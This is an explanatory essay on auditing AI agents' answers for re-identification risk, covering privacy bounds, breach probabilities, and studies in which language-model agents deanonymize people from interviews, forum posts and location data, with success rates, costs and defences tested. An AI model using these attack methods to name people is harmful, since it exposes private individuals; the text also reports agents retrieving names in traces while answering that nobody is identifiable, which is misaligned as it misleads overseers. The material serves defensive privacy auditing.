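Chen, LeFevre and Ramakrishnan (2007), in *Privacy Skyline*, argue that a data holder could not sensibly choose a value for b. Something as simple as "Bob has flu" takes one implication for every other disease on the list. An attacker allowed that many could instead rule out every disease but one for the target, so no release would ever be safe. They replace b with three numbers that a hospital manager could understand:

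- x, the number of sensitive values that the attacker knows the target does not have
- y, the number of other people whose sensitive values the attacker knows
- z, the number of people who are linked to the target in such a way that if any of them has the disease, so does the target

In their example, Tom is in a group of four patients, of whom one has AIDS, one has cancer and two have flu, so his chance of having AIDS is 1/4. An attacker who knows that Tom doesn't have cancer (x = 1) can raise this to 1/3. If the attacker also learns that Gary, another member of the group, has flu (y = 1), it becomes 1/2. The attacker may also know that Tom's wife Ann is a patient, and assume that if she has AIDS, he does too (z = 1). Half of the patients in her group have AIDS, so the same calculation as for Charlie and Hannah gives Tom a probability of 2/3.

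The data holder limits the probability for a given (x, y, z) and can set several limits at once. For example, a hospital might require the chance of identifying an AIDS patient to stay below 50 percent against attackers with (1, 1, 5), (1, 3, 4) or (1, 5, 2). None of these limits implies another, because each allows more of one kind of knowledge and less of another. Chen and colleagues call such a set of limits a *skyline*. k-anonymity is a special case in which the secret is which row belongs to whom, and the attacker knows the rows of k − 2 other people. At least two rows then remain, so the attacker can't be certain.

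A data holder can also start with a finished table and calculate its skyline, which shows how much attacker knowledge the table can withstand. Chen and colleagues did this for a release of the Adult records that met recursive (3, 6)-diversity, with occupation as the sensitive attribute. In the worst case, an attacker who learned the occupations of five other people could infer with at least 95 percent confidence that someone was an executive manager. The attacker would need to ask about five particular people, but could use the same skyline program to find out which five.

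In the Leeds claims file, Asha's probability with z = 0 is at most

1 / (4 − x − y).

It stays below 50 percent only if x + y is at most 1. For a manager who has heard about two engineers' eye tests and physiotherapy, x + y is already above 1. It would be reasonable to assume that a manager in an office of 12 knows at least this much.

### What bound would suit a language model

Neither b nor the three numbers were designed for a recipient who has a language model. A model has learned more general rules about illness, work and families than anyone could count, and if b were set high enough to allow for all of them, almost any informative answer would fail.

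It would be better for the auditor to assume that the recipient knows every relevant general rule, and to set limits only on assumed knowledge of individuals. Few models have learned which engineer in Leeds had an eye test, but the manager may know. Well-known people are an exception. Sweeney's ambassador with Hodgkin's disease would be at risk from parametric knowledge, because a model can probably list the ambassadors without looking them up.

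The auditor could apply this by asking a model which facts in an answer might go together, then recounting the matching set under each suggested rule. The split answer would match four candidates without a rule and one if the long absence goes with the cancer claim. This method borrows the idea of calculating a skyline from a finished release, and a human reviewer could judge its result more easily than a value of b. It would still give a false pass whenever the model failed to suggest the rule that mattered.

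It would also raise false alarms, because most general rules have exceptions. Some people with cancer keep working, and someone who has been away from work since March may have broken a leg or had a baby. An auditor who treated every plausible rule as certain could connect almost any two facts.

### Reasoning as probabilities

Probabilities allow for rules that are only usually true. Chen and colleagues define the *breach probability* as

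Pr(person has fact | release, knowledge),

the probability that an attacker with certain knowledge should give to a sensitive fact about a person after seeing the release. They calculate it by counting. Of all the possible tables that fit the release and the attacker's knowledge, it is the share in which the person has the fact. This treats every possible table as equally likely, as Martin and colleagues also do.

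*Anonymization with Worst-Case Distribution-Based Background Knowledge* (Wong, Fu and colleagues, 2009) drops that assumption and weights each possible table by how common a disease is in different groups. In its example, two of four patients have disease X, so each seems to have a 50 percent chance of having it. But the first two patients belong to a population in which 50 percent have X, and the other two belong to one in which 20 percent do. There are six ways to assign the two cases. The assignment that gives X to the first two patients has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. Four assignments give X to one patient from each population, and each has a weight of 0.04. The last gives X to the other two patients and has a weight of 0.01. The assignments in which the first patient has X have a total weight of 0.24 out of 0.33, so that patient's probability of having X is about 73 percent,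 well above the 50 percent limit the table seemed to provide.

The same method works for the split answer. Let λ be the number of times higher the odds of a long absence are for someone with cancer than for a colleague without it. Of the 16 pairs of claimant and absentee, the one in which both are Asha has a weight of λ and the other 15 have a weight of 1. Asha is the claimant in that pair and in three others, so the manager's probability that she made the cancer claim is

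(λ + 3) / (λ + 15).

If cancer doesn't affect absence, λ is 1 and the result is 25 percent, the same as from counting engineers. As λ grows, the result approaches the strict rule's 100 percent.

A language model could estimate λ from two questions, much as BRANCH breaks a description into separate queries. Suppose it estimates that half of people with a cancer claim take several months off work, compared with 5 percent of other employees. The odds of taking that leave are 1 to 1 for the first group and 1 to 19 for the second, so λ is 19 and Asha's probability is 22/34, or 65 percent. The answer would fail if the company's limit were 50 percent.

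The limit corresponds to a λ of 9, so the auditor only needs to know whether the true value is above or below 9. Even that may be impossible to determine. If λ could be wrong by a factor of five, the margin Zheng and colleagues used for k, Asha's probability could be anywhere between 36 and 89 percent.

Unlike a row or a rule, the probability also depends on what the recipient knows. A colleague who has noticed that Asha is the person who has been away since March can ignore the 12 pairs in which someone else is away. For that colleague, the probability is λ/(λ + 3), or 86 percent. An actuary abroad who has no directory has no names to assign probabilities to.

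The auditor could also ask a model for the final probability directly. This would cover conclusions that have no list of alternatives, such as the job search in the expense report, but it would leave no intermediate figures to check.

### What calibration would require

Breach probabilities are calibrated if, among cases given a probability of, say, 65 percent, the fact is true of about 65 percent of the people. To check this, the auditor needs many answers for which they know the truth, written for the same kinds of recipient as the real answers.

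Checking the individual estimates used in the calculation isn't enough. Zheng and colleagues found that models' estimates of single demographic shares match census records quite closely, but no census records how often people with cancer take long absences in small offices. Even with a perfect λ, the result would be wrong if the auditor had overlooked something the manager knew, such as that the absent colleague was on parental leave.

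A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. In an office with one cancer claim among 12 people, a model that always gave each person a probability of 1/12 would be perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities would stay the same even when an answer pointed to Asha. A score that rewards higher probabilities for the right person, such as the commonly used average squared error, avoids this problem. If the claim is Asha's, the error is 0.076 for the model that gives everyone 1/12, and 0.014 for a model that gives Asha 65 percent and splits the rest equally between the other three engineers.

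True diagnoses are hard to obtain, since collecting them would mean compiling the very information the audit is supposed to protect. A company could instead generate artificial offices, as many agent benchmarks do, but whoever writes the generator has to decide how often cancer leads to a long absence. The test would then only show whether the model's inferences match that decision.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

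Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved this in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). In simplified form, their theorem concerns a secret question with m possible answers, such as what type of claim Asha made. Take m possible datasets, each with a different answer to the question, and suppose that a reader of the release can tell which of them is the real one with an error rate of at most η. Then there is a set of beliefs about the data under which every answer is equally likely beforehand, but the release lets the reader guess the right one with probability at least

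1 − η.

To prove this, suppose the reader believes that one of these m datasets is real, each with probability 1/m. Before the release, the reader doesn't know which answer is right. The release reveals the real dataset, which contains the answer.

Any useful release, including a differentially private one, lets readers tell some datasets apart, so it can't be private against every possible belief. Take the noisy average health claim from earlier, with ε = 1, a cap of £12,000 per person and a noise scale of £1,000. Suppose a reader believes that either nobody in the office made a claim or all 12 people, including Asha, claimed the maximum. The true average is then either zero or £12,000. The reader can decide between them by checking whether the published figure is above £6,000, and will be wrong with probability ½e⁻⁶, or about 0.1 percent.

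This is consistent with the guarantee of differential privacy, which covers only what a reader can learn from one person's own data. Here the other 11 people's claims would reveal Asha's even if the company had left hers out, because the reader believes all the claims are connected. Kifer and Machanavajjhala give a more realistic example of social networks, where one person's presence can lead their friends to form links with each other.

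The theorem implies that no one can certify an agent's informative answer as safe for every recipient, whatever they believe. A better model of reasoning would not change this, because the theorem allows for any beliefs, however strange. Even "health costs rose this year" would reveal Asha's diagnosis to someone who was sure that costs could rise only if she had cancer.

But hardly anyone believes that. The theorem doesn't show that harmful beliefs are common, or that all assumptions are equally reasonable. An auditor can still certify that an answer is safe for a manager who has the directory, knows the claims of at most one other engineer, and believes that λ is between 4 and 100. The split answer fails that test if the limit is 50 percent, because the probability reaches 90 percent at the top of the range. The statement that one large claim explains the increase passes, because it doesn't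 favour any of the 12 staff. Anyone who disagrees with the verdict can see which assumption to challenge.

### What a successful model would have to predict

Martin et al., Chen et al. and Wong et al. studied tables divided into groups, and none tested an agent's answers. The definition of breach probability, the hardness results and the worst-case calculations come from their work. The split answer, the separate treatment of general and personal knowledge, and the formula with λ are untested extensions of it.

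A model of reasoning succeeds if it can predict which answers would let a given recipient identify someone. To test the row model, the auditor could remove one logged row and check whether an attacker who had only the remaining rows failed. If the attacker still succeeded, the link came from something outside the log. To test the rule model, the auditor could give two groups of readers the same answer and tell only one group the rule that supposedly makes the person identifiable. That group should identify the person far more often. If both groups did so equally often, the readers already knew the rule or didn't need it.

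For the split answer, simply counting the engineers gives each of them a probability of 1/4. The probability model would be worth the extra work only if its estimates, which include λ, had a lower average squared error than simple counting over many such answers.

For any of the three, the most important figure is how often a recipient can identify someone from an answer that passed. To be 95 percent confident that this happens less than 5 percent of the time, a company would have to test 59 independent answers that passed and find that none of them identified anyone. For a rate below 1 percent, it would need 299. The tests would also have to match the recipients, because results from actuaries abroad would not show how often the office manager could identify someone.

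## Testing an answer by trying to re-identify the person

An auditor can also test an answer by giving the text to a capable agent, which acts as the attacker and tries to name the person. The auditor doesn't have to list the facts in the text or estimate how many people share them, because the attacker works out which facts matter. With the split answer from Leeds, for example, an attacker might connect the cancer claim to the long absence even if the auditor had never thought of that connection.

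The attacker may name the right person, the wrong person or nobody. To tell whether a name is right, the auditor has to know who the person is. A company can usually look this up in its own records, but researchers who attack real anonymous texts often cannot.

### The motivated intruder

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires a test of this kind for data that an organisation considers anonymous. The ICO calls it the *motivated intruder* test in its guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* The intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify somebody, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and is willing to ask around or advertise for information. The guidance lists AI chatbots among the intruder's likely tools. For valuable data, such as confidential files, the ICO also tells organisations to consider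 intruders with specialist skills.

The ICO's guidance dates from March 2025, according to *About this guidance* (2025). The regulator is now reviewing it because of a new data law. In August 2026 it also opened its *Consultation on draft guidance about anonymisation, pseudonymisation and research* (2026). According to a law firm's summary, *ICO consults on draft guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research* (Leiu, 2026), the ICO warns in the draft that the content of free text may identify somebody even without direct identifiers.

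An intruder's relationship to the person matters as much as the intruder's skill. In one of the ICO's examples, an employee may realise that an absence statistic refers to a colleague they know is on long-term sick leave.

An agent with web access but no inside knowledge would probably fail to identify Asha from the original Leeds answer, which doesn't name the company or the city. The auditor therefore has to run a separate attack for each kind of recipient and give the agent what that recipient knows. For the manager, that is the staff directory, which lets the agent find Asha with one search. To test the answer for a colleague who has noticed her absence, the auditor would also have to tell the agent who has been away since March.

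d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, tried to re-identify people in a sample of the search data that EU law requires Google to share with rival search engines. They started with 98,501 named people who had taken part in events such as conferences, built profiles of them from public sources, and looked for their searches in the sample. Google confirmed matches for 0.094 percent, or about 93 people. Each match took about three hours of work and cost about €105.

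The team called this risk insignificant because it was below the 0.47 percent limit they had set beforehand. That limit accounts for contracts and security controls on the companies that receive the data, but no such controls apply to an office manager reading an answer. The team also assumed, without checking, that software would remove nearly all names from the searches.

### Interviews with known subjects

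Researchers can measure how often an attack succeeds only if they know who each text is about. *AgentDoxx* provides 822 synthetic interviews, each based on a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name and linked to a public page about themselves. A language model wrote the interviews from facts on those pages. Each interview has eight questions about using AI at work. The research team removed the direct identifiers it found.

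About half of the facts from the public pages appeared in the interviews, either directly or by implication. The interviews also looked realistic. When 30 people judged a mix of these and real interviews, they were right only 49.3 percent of the time, about as often as by chance.

The team tested 15 configurations, each a model combined with settings such as web access or the amount of reasoning. It openly asked each one to identify the interviewee, and excluded search results from the forum where the interviewees had given their names. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3 percent of interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards.

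All four models tested with and without web search did better with it. But without search, three open-weight models still identified 15 to 28 percent of the subjects using only what they had learned in training, while the fourth model, GPT-4.1 Mini, identified 2.8 percent. An auditor therefore can't rule out identification just because the recipient's agent has no web access.

When attackers could search, their main difficulty was finding the person. They gave the right name in 91.2 percent of cases where the subject's name appeared in a search result, but even the most successful searcher retrieved the name for only 53.3 percent of subjects.

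The attackers' confidence ratings also often distinguished correct guesses from wrong ones. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18 to 45 percent of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 percent of those marked as high or very high confidence. Someone who didn't know the true identities could therefore keep only the high-confidence names and be right most of the time.

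The subjects were unusually easy to find, since all of them had published details about themselves, and many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. Even among them, results varied widely by occupation. When only confident names are counted, the configurations identified an average of 51 percent of professors but only 6 percent of actors. The team attributes this to professors' employers, research fields and publications all appearing in public indexes, while many actors share the same credits. The 48 percent is therefore not an estimate for the general population, least of all for office staff when little about their work appears online.

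### Masking names and changing details

The *AgentDoxx* team then tested several defences on 143 of the interviews with 12 of the configurations. Every interview in this sample had already led at least one of the 12 to the right person, so the results show how well a defence protects people who are known to be identifiable. These are the percentages of subjects identified:

| Attacker | No defence | Names masked | False details | Privacy instruction |
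|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.2 | 85.3 | 56.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2 | 81.1 | 44.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 95.1 | 79.0 | 46.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7 | 35.0 | 14.7 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with search | 42.0 | 26.6 | 15.4 | 38.5 |
| Average of all 12 | 75.1 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 21.6 |

The first defence used a standard program to mask any remaining names of people, places and organisations. At least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3 percent of the interviews. The program changed only 0.42 percent of the characters, because the clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned alongside a project and a period of time, which is also how the Leeds answer identifies Asha.

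Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. Some attackers noticed the resulting contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person. This defence would be hard for an office agent to use, because a manager who asks why costs rose needs a true answer.

Auditors can also use attacks to learn what to remove. The team used records of successful attacks to train a small model to find the phrases that revealed people's identities. Deleting the phrases it marked lowered average accuracy to 35.1 percent, about as much as the false details did, and changed 2.64 percent of the characters. In Leeds, a similar record would show that the attacker needed both the role and the year, so deleting either one would raise the count to four.

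### What the answer shows and what the trace contains

The privacy instruction, which told the attackers not to identify anyone, lowered average accuracy the most, from 75.1 to 21.6 percent, but its effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra stopped naming people altogether, while Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people than without it.

It also shows that an auditor who looks only for names in final answers can miss some of the re-identification risk. The 12 configurations produced 1,716 responses under the instruction, and 989 of them named nobody. Of these, 58 percent still described the person in detail, for example by occupation, employer and field of research. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, with a particular type of lectureship and two named institutions. In 37 percent of the 989, the attacker had already found the person's name in its search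 results.

These two percentages measure different risks. The 58 percent concerns what a recipient would see. A detailed description may fit only one person, and the recipient could give it to another agent that has no such instruction. *AgentDoxx* doesn't report how many of the descriptions would lead to a name, so some may be harmless. An auditor could find out by trying to identify the person from each response.

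The 37 percent figure refers to the trace. A recipient who sees only an empty final answer doesn't learn a name that appears in the trace. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nobody correctly under the instruction but had retrieved the subject's name in 62 percent of the interviews. Others, such as staff who can open the logs, may still see that name. The search provider would also see it if the agent had used it in a query, as at least one of the attackers did.

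El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, similarly distinguish between *internal exposure*, where an agent handles private data while it works, *leakage*, where the data goes somewhere it should not, and *real harm*, where somebody exploits it. They tested groups of agents that divide a task among themselves. In 27.2 percent of runs, the final output contained private facts that the task did not require, compared with 68.8 percent for messages between the agents. In 41.7 percent of runs, the output contained no such facts but the messages or shared memory did.

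That last figure does not measure harm to recipients. El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary fact in an internal message as a violation, whether or not an outsider could ever read it, because companies store such messages and an intruder or a careless employee may read them later. For the Leeds manager, auditing the answer is enough unless the manager can also open the trace, in which case the audit should cover the trace too.

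### Accounts, interviews and location records

Other researchers have tried to re-identify real people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed direct identifiers from the summaries and asked an agent with web access to identify each user. It named 226 correctly (67 percent) and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users had made no effort to hide, and the team accepts that most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

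Several teams have tried to re-identify people in a set of interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025 after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work, and linked six of them to particular publications. Each link narrows the interviewee to the publication's authors, which means one person for a thesis and a few for a joint paper. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

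Lermen and colleagues identified nine scientists from the same interviews, and Ko and colleagues identified six. The *AgentDoxx* team attacked the full collection of 1,250 interviews, which also covers other professions, and found 43 matches that recurred when it repeated the attack. None of these teams had a list of the true names, so they had to judge whether the details matched. Anthropic told Li that participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

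Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether AI agents could identify 43 people in Switzerland from location data. All 43 had agreed to take part. To protect them, the team simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. The agents named 18 people correctly and one incorrectly, taking 17 minutes and costing $2.24 per person on average. The researchers also searched by hand and judged that 25 of the 43 were identifiable from public sources, so the agents found 72 percent of those.

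When Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack, they knew every true match, so they could calculate a success rate. For the AOL attack, they could report only the ten identities they had corroborated, because nobody knows how many of the 40 people a perfect attacker could find.

The researchers also tested the agent on 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, and it identified one person. They could confirm the name because the person belonged to their own group of at most 12 potential users. The agent combined a place, an employer, a research topic and the timing of events, none of which would have been enough alone. The group was similar in size to the Leeds office, but the person had a public record of publications and career moves that an engineer might not have.

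These attacks are cheap enough to run on samples of an agent's answers. Testing every answer would be harder, since a manager may not want to wait 17 minutes to learn why costs rose. The attacker's web searches could also reveal Asha's illness and job to the search provider, even if the auditor later blocks the answer.

### What a success proves

An attacker who picks the right person out of everybody on the web is very unlikely to have done it by luck. The auditor then knows that the answer can identify the person and has a record of how. This is stronger evidence than a low estimate of k, which may be wrong.

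An attacker is more likely to guess correctly by luck in a small group. If the agent writes only that an engineer made a cancer claim, and there are four engineers, an attacker who has to choose one will be right a quarter of the time by chance. In the ICO's view, an educated guess does not amount to a disclosure of personal data, even if it turns out to be correct. The intruder needs "a degree of certainty" that the information is about one person and not another.

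To allow for luck, the auditor could prepare 20 versions of the case and choose at random each time which engineer made the claim. An attacker who was only guessing would name about five correctly, and would get ten or more right only 1.4 percent of the time. An attacker who got ten right would almost certainly be using something in the answer.

### What a failure proves

A failed attack shows only that this attacker, with these sources, did not name the person on this occasion. In *AgentDoxx*, at least one attacker configuration identified the subject in 506 of the 822 interviews, but the best single configuration identified about 397. An auditor who relied on that configuration alone would have wrongly passed at least 109 interviews, more than a fifth of the 506. The other 316 interviews may include people whom a better attacker could identify.

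The interviews with scientists support the same conclusion. If all nine names that Lermen and colleagues found are right, at least three belong to people whom Li had not linked to any publication.

An attacker model can also fail because it refuses the task. GPT-5.6 Terra identified 95 percent of the people in the defence sample, but none of them from the same interviews under the privacy instruction. If an auditor used a model that avoids naming people, almost every answer would pass.

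In the study by Thees and colleagues, the attacking agents reported five identifiable people as not identifiable. In two of those cases, they had found the correct name but decided that the evidence was too weak. An auditor should therefore read the attacker's trace as well as its conclusion, because a recipient who recognised the name might need no further evidence.

A failure still tells the auditor something. Suppose half of a company's answers make somebody identifiable, and the attacker finds 72 percent of those people, as the Swiss agents did, and never gives a right name by luck. The chance that an answer is identifying after a failed attack is

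(0.5 × 0.28) / (0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5) = 22 percent.

The attack has lowered the risk from 50 percent, but more than one in five of the answers that passed would still identify somebody.

Repeating the attack helps because results vary between runs. *AgentDoxx* found that the same real interview could lead to different candidates each time, while Thees and colleagues ran each case only once and so could not measure this variation. But repeated failures are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because an attacker that fails for lack of access to the staff directory will fail every time.

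Testing a larger sample of answers has the same weakness. If the attacker identifies nobody from 59 answers that passed, the 5 percent limit on false passes holds only for that attacker, not for a stronger one or one who knows the staff.

### When a pass expires

An answer that passes this test can fail later, even if the text stays the same, because models improve. In the *AgentDoxx* defence sample, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42 percent of the subjects. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified up to 95 percent from the same interviews. Both percentages are high because of how the team chose the sample, but the difference shows how quickly a test result can become outdated.

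The information available to an attacker also grows over time. Li describes an interview that the agent could not link to a publication because the scientist's paper was probably still under review. The agent had already found earlier papers by a similar group of authors, and the interview may become identifiable once the new paper appears.

The ICO tells organisations to reassess the risk when new attacks or datasets appear and before new recipients get access. In its example, a researcher asks a public authority for statistics about a programme every year. The authority provides them three times, then refuses the fourth request. By then the programme has fewer participants, and a high-profile event has led to media reports about them.

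The authority can stop publishing, but a company cannot take back an answer that a manager has already read. Retesting old answers would show the company who is now at risk without removing the risk. It is safer to test each answer before release with a stronger attacker than the recipient is likely to have, and to give it a few more facts than the recipient is likely to know. This will cause more false alarms.

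### Wrong names

A failed attack may still harm somebody by naming the wrong person. When the *AgentDoxx* attackers had the right name in their search results but gave a different answer, 81.6 percent of those answers named a specific person unconnected to the interview. Under the privacy instruction, 727 responses named somebody, and judging by the accuracy figures, about half of those did not include the right name.

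Outside such tests, a larger share of the names an agent gives are likely to be wrong. In Lermen and colleagues' Hacker News test, the agent correctly identified 67 percent of people and gave wrong names for about 7 percent, so about a tenth of its names were wrong. The researchers expect it to identify fewer ordinary users, but see no reason for it to guess wrongly more often. If it identified only 5 percent of ordinary users and still gave wrong names for 7 percent, more than half of its names would be wrong.

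In Leeds, a wrong name could lead the manager to believe that a healthy colleague has cancer. An auditor who recorded only correct identifications would count this as a pass. The auditor should record wrong names separately, especially confident ones, because a recipient is more likely to act on those. Adding false details to an answer could make things worse by pointing the recipient away from the right person and towards somebody else.

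### Whether k predicts who can be named

No published study appears to have tested whether an estimated k predicts which people an agent can name. If small values of k did predict successful re-identification, an auditor could save effort by estimating k for most answers and attempting re-identification only on the doubtful ones.

The closest studies use the estimated number of matching people to define re-identification. In the benchmark by Krčo and colleagues, a person counts as re-identified if the attacker recovers a direct identifier or if that number is below five. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which extends the benchmark to Malaysia, uses the same rule. The attacker in these tests never has to find the person, so the results can't show whether the number predicts an attacker's ability to name them.

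As a sanity check, Li and colleagues compared estimates of k with the number of identifiers in each question, but not with the results of attacks. *AgentDoxx* records which people the agents named but does not estimate k.

A study could estimate k for each interview and compare it with how often the attacking agents succeed. It could then check its estimates against the 1/k bound. For 100 texts with an estimated k of ten, the agents should name the right person in about ten at most. If they did so in 30, the estimates would be too high, or the extractor would have missed facts that the agents used.

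A low success rate would be harder to interpret, because a description of an actor might fit only one person and still give an agent nothing useful to search for. The value of k measures how many people fit a description, but an attack's success also depends on whether the attacker can find them. The success rate tracks k most closely when the recipient has a complete list of candidates, as the Leeds manager does.

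The *AgentDoxx* team is withholding its interviews to prevent misuse, but plans a hosted service where other researchers could run tests. A company that calibrated its estimates against its staff directory could also give several attackers the same descriptions, along with the directory. If the attackers' success correlated with the exact count but not with the estimate, the company would know that the problem was in the estimator. If their success correlated with neither, the attackers would be using facts that the count had left out, or failing to use the directory properly.
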